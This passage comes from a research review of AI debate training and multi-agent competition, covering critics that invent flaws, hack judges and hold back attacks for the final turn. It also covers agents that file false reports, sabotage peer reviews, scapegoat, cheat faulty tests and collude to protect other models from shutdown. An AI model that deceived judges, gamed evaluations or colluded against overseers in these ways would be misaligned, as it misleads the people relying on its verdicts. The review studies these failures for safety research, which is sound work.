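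The solver and critic split the reward the same way in both sets of runs, so the reward for beating the solver did not change. Only the judge's ability to check objections changed, and the critic's dishonesty changed with it. This is good evidence that unchecked objections are the problem. It doesn't rule out rivalry as a cause, because the critic was competing in both sets of runs and quibbled even when the judge was checking carefully.

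Kenton and colleagues also matched critics from one stage of training against solvers from slightly earlier or later stages. The critic became better at winning during roughly the first quarter of training, and the solver during roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

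All of this evidence comes from reading transcripts, partly with automated help. Nobody counted what share of the critic's objections were spurious, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate. Its messages grew longer and longer, and the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

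They conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. This qualifies their main finding a good deal, because debate protected the judge from the solver only after the team had found a way to protect the judge from the critic.

A word limit can keep critics from explaining subtle errors. It could also favour bluffing, since alleging a flaw usually takes fewer words than demonstrating one. These problems may be smaller in competition maths, where a critic can often identify a mistake in a sentence or two. A flaw in a long program or a research plan may take more words to identify.

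### Other ways of rewarding the critic

Kenton and colleagues tried some less competitive alternatives. As mentioned earlier, allowing draws was no better than having no critic. Nor were frozen critics, which were existing models that the team did not train. They take this to mean that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In *RLAC*, critics that kept learning also did better than fixed ones, though an outside validator checked the objections. The DeepMind experiments were preliminary, and the team gives few details of them.

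Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, while keeping the solver frozen. The critic therefore had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. It improved, but only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

This experiment could have been the most direct test of whether rivalry causes the bluffing, because the critic gained nothing from getting a correct answer rejected. But the team did not study its transcripts, so nobody knows whether these critics invented fewer flaws. The reward also depended on an answer key, which a developer would not normally have.

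### A judge that came to reject correct answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team, which trained models in a similar way and found that the judge became less reliable. That team used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, as both solver and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The math problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the longer version of the debate, the solver proposed a solution, the critic responded, the solver replied, and the critic gave the final response.

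After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or said they weren't full proofs, which most MATH problems don't require. When the team used the Qwen model itself as judge, false rejections also rose, but more slowly and not as far.

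In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree at first. It would say that the solution appeared correct, wait for the solver's reply, and then declare the solution wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

The solver's accuracy on new problems rose throughout. With the Llama judge, the final accuracy of solvers trained by debate fell between that of a solver trained on the judge's verdict alone and that of one trained on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods differed little, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

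The team blames two features of the game. The critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, not for being honest, and it always spoke last. Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be complete, because DeepMind's main design had both features and the standard judge remained reliable for much longer.

Several other differences may have mattered. DeepMind's standard judge reasoned at length, and its critic had at most 150 words. DeepMind also used problems that were harder for its model. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve nearly all of its problems before training. They think the team limited how much the model could write to leave room for improvement. When a solver gets nearly everything right, a critic that never concedes has to make up nearly all of its objections.

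The published results come from a single random seed, although the team says its other runs looked similar. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the solver without a critic, and it didn't test an untrained critic. These limitations weaken the claim that debate improved the solver, but they matter less for the critic's behaviour, which is visible in the transcripts and appeared with both judges.

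A contest between two solvers might not have avoided the problem. When the same team let both models propose solutions, the models often proposed essentially the same one. They then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial details.

### Replies and the last word

When DeepMind's judge was weak, a rebuttal made its verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached under the standard judge without a rebuttal. The weak judge's reliability still declined during training, at about the same rate as the standard judge's had, but from a lower starting point.

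One problem in these debates gave y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ, and asked for r + s, where r/s is x + y in lowest terms. The solver found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27, which add up to 448/81, so the answer was 529. It had also checked both values in the original equation. The critic told the judge to look closely at the solver's derivative of (ln t)/t, implying that it was wrong without naming a mistake. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in the solver's favour.

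The critic kept bluffing even when the solver could reply, and the solver's rebuttals also began to use bold type, capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues call the judge's better verdicts a tentative positive sign, but say neither player learned the behaviour the researchers had hoped for. It seems a judge can benefit from hearing both sides even when both exaggerate.

In the Qwen experiment the solver had a rebuttal too, but the critic spoke again afterwards and learned to save its attack until then. Who speaks last may matter more than whether the solver can reply. This is a guess, because neither team varied only the order of speaking.

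Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with untrained models but had warned that rebuttals might still help during training. In DeepMind's experiments, rebuttals did help during training, at least for a weak judge whose critic had learned to bluff.

### Picking the best critique instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and they are hard to interpret because the solver and critic change together. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried a substitute that needs no training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open-weight model then judged each exchange by estimating the probability that the solution was correct.

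To imitate a critic trained to win, the team calculated what would happen if it drew ten of the 50 critiques at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one that hurt the solver most. If the critiques are ranked from 1 (least damaging) to 50 (most damaging), the chance of keeping the critique with rank k after n draws is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

With ten draws, the most damaging critique has an 18% chance of being kept, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The team selected solutions in the same way, favouring those that scored best after criticism, so it could vary the pressure on the solver and the critic separately.

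The 28 questions came from programming contests, logic puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Choosing solutions solely for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this drop and also improved accuracy on Lean, but choosing the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and logic but reduced it on Lean, where giving the solver extra room to think was more useful.

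The effect varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger selection of critiques did help, because the winning critiques contained an input that would make the program fail. On another question, even the best critiques contained no such input, and selecting among them made the results worse.

One of the winning critiques shows how hard it can be to classify an objection. The question asked how many steps, on average, a random walk takes to visit every vertex of a tree with N arms, each M vertices long. The solver had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) because it fitted the one example it had. In a weak critique, the critic calculated an average of 6 steps for two arms of length one and noted that this matched the formula. The judge put the solver's chance of being right at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same case and declared the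 formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

Both calculations were wrong. The walk starts in the middle of a line of three vertices, so its first step takes it to one end, and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average, which makes the correct answer 5. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but it won with a false calculation. Anyone checking the objection line by line would have rejected it, and the solver would have kept its reward for a wrong answer.

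Arcadia Alignment's result leaves open whether training a critic does harm or good. The prompts forbade the critic to concede, so even the unselected critiques were attacks. The experiment therefore compared ordinary attacks with effective ones, and did not compare a competitive critic with an honest one. Selection also works on one question at a time, whereas a critic in training can learn a trick that works on every question, as the Qwen critic did. The team acknowledges this limitation and adds that it had too few samples to detect small benefits.

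This may also explain why frozen critics looked adequate here and inadequate at DeepMind. Over a long training run, a solver can learn what a frozen critic tends to miss. Picking the best of twenty solutions gives it much less opportunity.

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's report suggests instead averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which improved accuracy considerably. Picking the harshest of the same number of critiques made little further difference, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

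### Does the solver suffer?

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they deploy only the solver's first answer. The team behind the Qwen experiment thinks this argument has merit, but also thinks the hacked judge may be the experiment's most important finding. They disagree about whether a solver can keep learning from a judge that rejects so many of its correct answers.

The solver can still learn from a harsh critic if the critic is equally hard on right and wrong answers. The Qwen team subtracted the group's average from each attempt's reward, as described earlier, and kept the solver's rewards separate from the critic's. Suppose a right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the answers score +0.2 and −0.2. Now suppose a harsh critic reduces both rewards by 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.1. The average falls to 0.3, and the scores are still +0.2 and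 −0.2. The judge now rejects right answers five times as often, but the solver learns exactly what it would have learned otherwise. The critic can also be harsher on some questions than on others without changing what the solver learns, because the method compares only attempts at the same question.

A harsh critic can even make the solver's reward more informative while the judge's verdicts get worse overall. In the following example, the solver is right 90% of the time.

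| | No critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 67% | 45% |
| Extra reward for being right | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MCC | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The share of correct verdicts falls because most answers are right and the judge now rejects most of them. But the critic reduces a wrong answer's chance of being accepted more than a right one's, so the solver gains three times as much from being right. Something like this could explain why the Qwen solver kept improving. The team measured the share of correct verdicts, which can fall while the advantage of being right grows. DeepMind's MCC suits this question better because it depends less on how common right answers are.

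The argument fails if the critic wins nearly every debate. Suppose the judge votes for right answers 2% of the time and for wrong ones 1% of the time, with eight votes per answer. Right answers still get more votes on average. But in a group of four right and four wrong answers, there is a 38% chance that no answer gets a vote, and then the solver learns nothing. In most other groups the solver gets only one or two votes, so luck largely decides which answers the training reinforces. DeepMind's solver was in roughly this situation before the word limit, when its accuracy collapsed.

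It also fails if the critic's usual objection counts against right answers more than wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a surprising right answer. A critic that has learned to object to skipped steps will criticise a short, correct solution more harshly than a long, wrong one that spells out every step. Training could then teach the solver to write long solutions rather than correct ones.

Crude bluffs are therefore less worrying in one respect than subtle ones. A critic that makes the same accusation against every solution lowers all the scores by about the same amount, so it does little harm until it starts winning almost every time. False objections adapted to each solution are more likely to change how the solutions rank. The objections in DeepMind's runs and the Qwen experiment were mostly crude.

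Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their training with a fifth of the problems and no critic. They concluded that a solver's skill at persuading the judge carries over to new problems more readily than its skill at maths, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. A critic's tricks probably carry over too, and so may a solver's defences against them. A solver that learns to sound beyond criticism could earn more reward without getting more answers right.

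So far, better answers still seem to earn higher rewards despite the critics' behaviour. The solver's accuracy stayed near its peak at DeepMind and kept rising in the Qwen experiment. But both teams used maths problems with known answers, and Arcadia Alignment's tasks also had results that a computer could check. On such tasks a right answer differs sharply from a wrong one, so a critic would have to treat them very unevenly to reverse their order. Two research plans or two essays may differ only slightly in quality, and a small bias in the critic could then decide which one the solver learns from.

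The developer would also find it harder to notice when a critic is doing harm. On maths problems, both teams could see whether the solver was still improving while the critic misbehaved. On tasks without an answer key, the developer would see only that the critic wins a lot, whether it is harmlessly harsh or misleading the solver. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on such tasks and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, to check whether the solver's answers are improving.

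## Whether rank itself causes the bad behaviour in groups of AI agents

In the main debate-training experiments, the critic always had a rival. Researchers who study groups of agents have varied more conditions, including the instructions, the alliances between agents and how much an agent gains from an attack. However, they haven't trained the agents on the outcome of the contest, so the agents mostly learn about the reward from a prompt.

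### A debate that only one agent survives

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma and colleagues gave a task to a group of four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4). In each round, every model read the whole discussion so far and wrote a new proposal. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that this was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and "be removed from the platform".

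Another model then rated each proposal from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory tone, boasting and aggressiveness. The average of these ratings is the over-competition score. On search questions, accuracy is the share of responses that contain the right answer. On the open-ended tasks, factuality is the average truth rating an AI fact-checker gave the claims in a proposal.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | One survivor | One survivor, with a fair judge |
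|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The survival instructions made the models much more boastful and aggressive on the open-ended tasks, and their claims became less accurate. Both effects were small on search questions. A group of ten models with the same instructions scored 0.23 for accuracy, almost as high as the four models in the ordinary debate.

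The fair judge was another model that scored the proposals and gave advice after each round. It calmed the debates, but accuracy on search questions fell to 0.10, a larger drop than competition had caused. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches require. Guessing would also help on their measure, which counts any response that includes the right answer as correct. Another possible reason is that the judge had no answer key, and its criteria included how confident an answer sounded.

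These scores are weak evidence about false accusations. The aggressiveness rating covers insults, but also calling a rival's ideas incomplete or inferior, which a good critic sometimes has to do. One model dismissed the other proposals on surveillance as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric", which is rude but hard to call true or false. The drop in factuality shows that the models made more false claims, but the score doesn't separate claims about rivals from claims about the topic.

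A version with voting comes closer to measuring sabotage. In each round, the models voted on whose proposal was worst, and the model with the most votes left the debate. A model then read the voters' explanations and rated them from 0 to 4 for scapegoating, which meant voting to protect oneself rather than because the proposal seemed bad. Between the first and third rounds, scapegoating ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research proposals.

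This could reflect mounting pressure, but it could also reflect the shrinking size of the group. The models' average survival times suggest that usually only two remained by the third round, most often o3 and Gemini. Each then had only one rival to vote against, and those two models may have been more inclined to scapegoat from the start. Models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard tended to last longer, contrary to Münster's theory, which predicts that votes would single out the strongest models.

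The main difficulty is that the survival instructions introduced several things together. Ma and colleagues write each agent's objective as

λ₁ · success at the task + λ₂ · success against rivals

and treat the instructions as raising λ₂ from zero. But the same instructions also threatened the loser with removal and made the discussion sound like a fight. Any of these could have made the models more aggressive. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of simulated agents that need energy to survive, cites another simulation in which pressure to survive led to more cooperation, so even a threat of removal doesn't always work in the same direction.

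Asking the models didn't settle whether rank itself causes the bad behaviour. When the researchers asked o3 why it had been too competitive, its answers blamed the rules 86% of the time if it had been told that it lost, and 7% of the time if it had been told that it won.

### False accusations under the same reward

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, counted false accusations directly. They simulated marketing agents competing for votes from social media users, chatbot services competing for customers, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report anyone who broke them. In the basic version, nobody checked the reports, and any report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the game.

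Half of the agents were copies of a Qwen model trained on bad advice and insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The other half were trained on good advice and secure code. Both halves competed for the same rewards.

In the marketing and chatbot contests, a much larger share of reports were false among the badly trained agents than among the well-trained ones. Only the badly trained agents wrote in their private reasoning about using reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or instructed them to. The well-trained agents could also report competitors and had the same incentive to do it, but they mostly reported real violations. A competitive reward was therefore not enough to make every model lie, at least without training on that reward.

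The payoffs still seem to have mattered. In the lake setting, even the badly trained agents mostly made accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fishing company gains most from removing those that overfish. This explanation is plausible, but the settings also differed in many other ways.

Agents told to win at all costs also filed somewhat more false reports in the marketing and chatbot contests than agents given a friendly prompt. They filed as many as the badly trained agents only when the prompt also hinted at using reports as a weapon. On the lake, the instruction to win at all costs alone led agents to file far more false reports than the badly trained ones did. There was no neutral prompt, so some of the difference could come from the friendly prompt making agents more honest.

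The counts are approximate because an AI model judged which agents had broken the rules. Checks by a stronger model suggested that the first model missed some violations, so some reports counted as false may have been true.

Much milder changes in wording can matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. The instructions forbade them to write code just to get past the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work.

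This looked like an effect of being in a team, but the team instructions contained an extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A comparison between ranked and unranked agents could go wrong in the same way if their instructions differed in anything besides the reward.

### Reviewers who compete with authors

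In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring sabotage itself. They simulated a scientific conference in which 50 language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's work over ten rounds. Four reviewers scored each paper, and the conference accepted the 27% with the highest average scores. A reviewer could therefore help its own papers by lowering a competitor's score.

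In the simulation, each reviewer received the honest score for a paper. The reviewer could report that score or, if the paper belonged to a rival, a score two levels lower, such as 3 instead of 6. The conference audited 1% of dishonest scores and barred the reviewers who gave them from submitting papers for two rounds. Because reviewers knew the honest score, a lowered score couldn't be a mistake about the paper's quality, whereas a critic's bad objection can be.

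In some conferences, ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, whose members could also give each other's papers the top score. The researchers initially told ring members to maximise acceptances for the whole ring, which made sabotage more valuable to them. Suppose an act of sabotage frees one place, and any of 50 rejected papers is equally likely to take it. A reviewer with one of those papers has a 2% chance of benefiting. If all five ring members have a paper among the 50, the ring has a 10% chance, while the risk of an audit stays the same.

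To test whether this explained the behaviour, the researchers then told ring members to count only their own papers. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the option.

| Model | Submission limit | Ring members' goal | Conference without rings | Reviewers outside the rings | Ring members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fixed | Shared | 12% | 12% | 75% |
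| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fixed | Own papers only | – | 12% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Depends on past scores | Shared | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Fixed | Shared | 14% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Fixed | Own papers only | – | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Depends on past scores | Shared | 10% | 11% | 32% |

Ring members sabotaged less when the shared goal was removed, but they still did so much more than other reviewers. The gap between the two groups shrank to 44% of its original size for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. These figures varied between runs, from 36% to 58% for DeepSeek and from 49% to 90% for Qwen.

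The researchers also simulated reviewers that only calculated which choice would get the most papers accepted. With the ring's goal removed, these reviewers sabotaged slightly less inside the rings (14%) than outside (17%). The acceptances the language models stood to gain therefore can't explain their extra sabotage. Li and colleagues attribute it to loyalty to the group, which fits earlier findings that language models favour their own side.

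Loyalty is a reasonable explanation, but without the shared goal, members still knew that they belonged to an alliance, saw their allies' submissions and could raise their allies' scores. They may have inferred that helping the alliance was part of the job. A ring with no connection to reviewing would better test whether membership alone makes agents hostile to outsiders.

Loyalty can also lead models to protect each other. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports experiments in which models used deception and sabotage to keep other models from being shut down. An overseer may therefore have to watch for collusion as well as attacks. A two-player debate has no outsiders to gang up on, so group hostility is mainly a concern when several models rank one another.

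### What happened when sabotage gained more

The same conference can be used to test how the size of the stake affects sabotage. Under a fixed limit of three submissions, sabotage only opens a place that any rejected paper might take. Under another rule, an author's average past score determines how many papers it may submit, from one to five. A low mark can then reduce how many papers a rival may submit in later rounds, so an agent gains more from each act of sabotage.

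The payoff-maximising reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time under the fixed limit and 61% when past scores set future limits. Compared with honest reviewing, the total true value of the accepted papers fell by 1.5% and 13.5% respectively.

Higher stakes don't reliably make a language model sabotage more if it was not trained on the outcome, even when the payoffs clearly favour sabotage. In conferences without rings, sabotage rose from 12% to 20% for DeepSeek when the stakes increased, but fell from 14% to 10% for Qwen. Training on the outcome would probably push both models toward the behaviour of the payoff-maximising reviewers, but nobody has tested this here.

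Sabotage also did not discourage the DeepSeek agents acting as authors, although it had discouraged Carpenter's students. Under the fixed limit, these agents submitted nothing in 13% of their decisions when reviewers had to be honest, and in 7% when reviewers could sabotage. The total value of accepted papers was 8% higher when sabotage was possible, but this may be because the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, so more submissions mean more accepted papers.

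None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rank, because every reviewer who could sabotage was also competing for a limited number of places. The 12% to 14% sabotage rate outside the rings could come from the competition, or partly from the instructions, which described sabotage as an option.

### Ranking the critics instead

A ranking can also change how critics treat work by someone who isn't their competitor. In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three AI reviewers assessed real conference submissions. Another model, acting as area chair, decided whether to accept each paper and scored the reviews. The best reviewer in each group gained 100 rating points, the worst lost 100 and the middle one stayed the same. The six reviewers had different personalities, including a careful expert and a bluffer who had read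 only part of the paper.

When only the area chair could see the ratings, it accepted 86% of the papers it should have accepted. When the reviewers could also see their own ratings and adjust their approach, it accepted 64% of them. The share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance rose from 53% to 58%, and overall accuracy rose from 67% to 70%. Lower-quality reviewers such as the bluffer recovered some of their lost points, mostly by changing their tone, confidence or choice of criticisms rather than by reviewing more thoroughly.

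This resembles the finding that human reviewers rejected more good pictures under competition, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a difference of about five papers. The simulation covered 60 papers, and the reported percentages imply that about 22 deserved acceptance. The area chair accepted about 19 of these in one condition and about 14 in the other.

The reviewers' ratings also depended on rank in every condition. The conditions differed in whether the reviewers could see the ratings and adapt to them. If the area chair had given each reviewer an absolute score, the reviewers might have learned to please it in the same way, which would be judge hacking rather than an effect of rank.

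### Agents that harm each other without a ranking

Some models fail to help each other even when they gain nothing by withholding help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of the same model in a group and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent needed information that the others held. Sharing was free, and agents kept whatever they shared.

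Groups of o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed. To find out why, the researchers had a program take over one side of the exchange. When the program answered every request for information, o3 completed 95% of the possible tasks, so the model could handle the work. When the program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, the completion rate was 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91% and 99% in the same test.

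In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no bargaining. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a task's revenue, nearly tripled o3's output.

However, the agents may not always have withheld information deliberately. The smaller o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary play but completed only 17% of possible tasks when the program made the requests, perhaps because it struggled with so many requests.

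Seeing each other's revenue may have led the agents to compete even though they were instructed to cooperate. This is plausible because students in Charness's study sabotaged each other for rank alone. When Yadav and colleagues hid the revenue figures, public messages and the agents' notes on their earlier reasoning, output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. They hid all three together, so we can't tell how much of the change came from hiding revenue.

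In Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues' *neuralFOMO* (2025), models gave up points to get ahead of a peer. In one version, a model could take five points and give the peer seven, or take four and give the peer one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently took four, which put them three points ahead instead of two behind. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave up even more points to do the peer more damage. But the instructions presented the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead, so the models may have assumed that the higher score would win.

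Agents with incompatible goals can also come into open conflict when there is no prize for coming first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. The agents weren't ranked, but each one's progress undid another's, which gave them much the same reason to interfere as a constant-sum reward does.

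### What a clean test would look like

Each of these experiments had competition throughout, had none, or introduced it along with other changes. A clean test would keep the agents, the task and the means of attack the same and change only whether the reward depends on rank or on an absolute standard.

Li and colleagues' conference could provide such a test with one change to its acceptance rule. At present, it accepts the top 27% of papers. In the comparison version, it would accept every paper whose average score reached a fixed cutoff, chosen so that honest reviewers would again accept about 27%. Reviewers could still lower a rival's score by two levels, with the same risk of an audit, but this would no longer help their own papers. With everyone reviewing for themselves and the submission limit fixed,

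effect of rank = sabotage rate under ranking − sabotage rate under the fixed cutoff

If 12% of reviewers' choices were sabotage under ranking and 10% were under the cutoff, rank would explain only two percentage points. The rest would come from other causes, such as spite or the suggestion in the instructions. If the rate under the cutoff were 1%, rank would explain 11 of the 12 percentage points.

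Both groups' instructions would have to be the same except for the acceptance rule. The current instructions remind reviewers that the papers under review compete with their own, so the researchers would need to remove that reminder and let agents infer the competition from the rule. Both groups should also see the same information about other agents' scores, because a visible ranking might affect them even when it doesn't affect acceptance. To measure the effect of hostile wording, the researchers could repeat both versions with an instruction to win at all costs. Testing several neutral wordings would show whether the result depended on a single phrase.

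For spurious objections, the reviewers would write criticisms for a judge instead of choosing a score, and the test would need a third reward.

| Reward | Does a rival's lower score help? | Does a successful false objection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard for the agent's own answer | No | No |
| Bounty for each objection the judge upholds | No | Yes |
| Rank against the other agents | Yes | Yes |

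The researchers would use questions with known answers to count false objections. If unchecked objections are the cause, the bounty should produce about as many false ones as ranking does, provided that a successful objection earns the same on average under both. If ranking produces more, rivalry itself causes some of them. Repeating the test with larger and smaller rewards would show whether the difference grows with the reward.

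Testing with prompts alone might give a misleading answer. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), which proposes experiments for separating the causes of cooperation, warns that it isn't clear what models want. A student knows what $25 is worth, but a model may not care about getting a simulated paper accepted. The paper suggests, among other remedies, training models to respond to particular incentives. The test would therefore need a second stage, in which researchers train copies of the same model under each reward and measure their behaviour again. In the debate experiments, critics instructed to be honest still learned to attack correct answers, which suggests that this stage matters.

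The test would also have to be large enough to detect a modest effect. It would need about 700 choices under each reward to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sabotage rate of 10% from one of 15% at the usual 5% significance level. This figure assumes that the choices are independent, but agents in the same conference affect each other, so the researchers would need to spread the choices over many conferences. Li and colleagues ran 90 conferences with language models, involving about 140,000 decisions.

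## Rewarding only objections that survive a check

Developers can discourage false objections by rewarding a critic's objection only if it is true. The critic and solver can still compete under this rule. The hard part is finding a reliable way to check the objection, whether with a program, an encyclopedia, a human expert or another AI model.

### Testing one flaw at a time

In *RLAC*, an outside validator tests the flaw the critic names. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. The contest is therefore still constant-sum, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates.

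One task was to write short biographies. The critic picked a sentence and stated, in at most eight words, the allegedly false claim it contained. The validator first checked that the sentence really made that claim, so the critic couldn't win by misquoting the solver. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

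| Training method | Share of facts correct | Validator checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model that scores the whole text | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every fact | 0.867 | 439,000 |
| Critic chooses which fact to check | 0.889 | 77,000 |

On programming tasks, the critic wrote an input meant to break the solver's program. The validator ran it on both the solver's program and a reference program, and counted a flaw if the outputs differed. The gain was smaller here, with one Qwen model's average score across several benchmarks rising from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran the existing tests on every program reached 55.9, but it ran about 7.9 million tests during training, compared with 192,000 for the critic's method.

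The critic still made many false accusations. By the sixteenth round of training on biographies, about 60% of the facts it singled out were correct. It had to accuse something in every biography, and the solver was making fewer mistakes. Failed accusations did not harm the solver, which still earned the full reward. A developer using this method should therefore worry more about how often false accusations succeed than about how often the critic makes them.

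When the team replaced the validator's results with random ones, a smaller model's share of correct facts fell to 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 it had before training. This shows that the method needs a working validator. It is weaker evidence about the critic's honesty, because random results also give the solver nothing to learn from.

### The right verdict for invented reasons

A critic can also have a reason to invent flaws when it has no rival. The critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5 and a proof with a fatal error 0. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs. The critic's reward was at first

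format × (1 − |critic's score − experts' score|)

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This reward protects correct proofs fairly well, because a critic that gives a perfect proof 0.5 loses half its reward and one that gives it 0 loses all of it. But on flawed proofs, the reward doesn't depend on the problems the critic lists. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a critic that also gives it 0.5 earns the full reward even if it made up every problem it listed.

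DeepSeek's researchers therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to review critiques. Experts first rated a set of critiques on whether the problems were real and justified the score, and the second model learned to predict these ratings. The critic's reward became

format × score accuracy × rated quality of the critique

A critic that gives the right score for invented reasons now earns nothing if the second model rates its critique 0.

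On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate. But the ratings came from the second model, which the critic had been trained to satisfy. The critic may have stopped inventing flaws, or it may have learned which invented flaws the second model tends to accept. Expert ratings of critiques from before and after the change would help show which happened.

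In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), human experts marked the errors in 888 proofs written by AI models, and another model compared each critique with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% of the invalid proofs for sound reasons. So about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

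Kong and colleagues also trained a smaller critic, first with a reward for the verdict alone and then with a reward that also covered its reasons. They tested each version on 94 new proofs.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
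| The same, with more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| The same, with correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding sound reasons raised the share of invalid proofs the critic caught by five percentage points, a small difference for a test of this size, and hardly reduced false rejections. Adding about 1,200 correct proofs, which models had made by repairing flawed ones, reduced false rejections much more. Most of the earlier training proofs contained errors, so the critic had seen too few correct ones. A critic can become too harsh because of its training examples, even if its reward doesn't favor harshness.

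Many critics are still rewarded only for a correct verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a critic of coding agents by giving it +1 for correctly predicting whether an agent's work passes its tests, and −1 otherwise. According to *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a critic guessing at random is right half the time, so these rewards reinforce many critiques with faulty reasoning.

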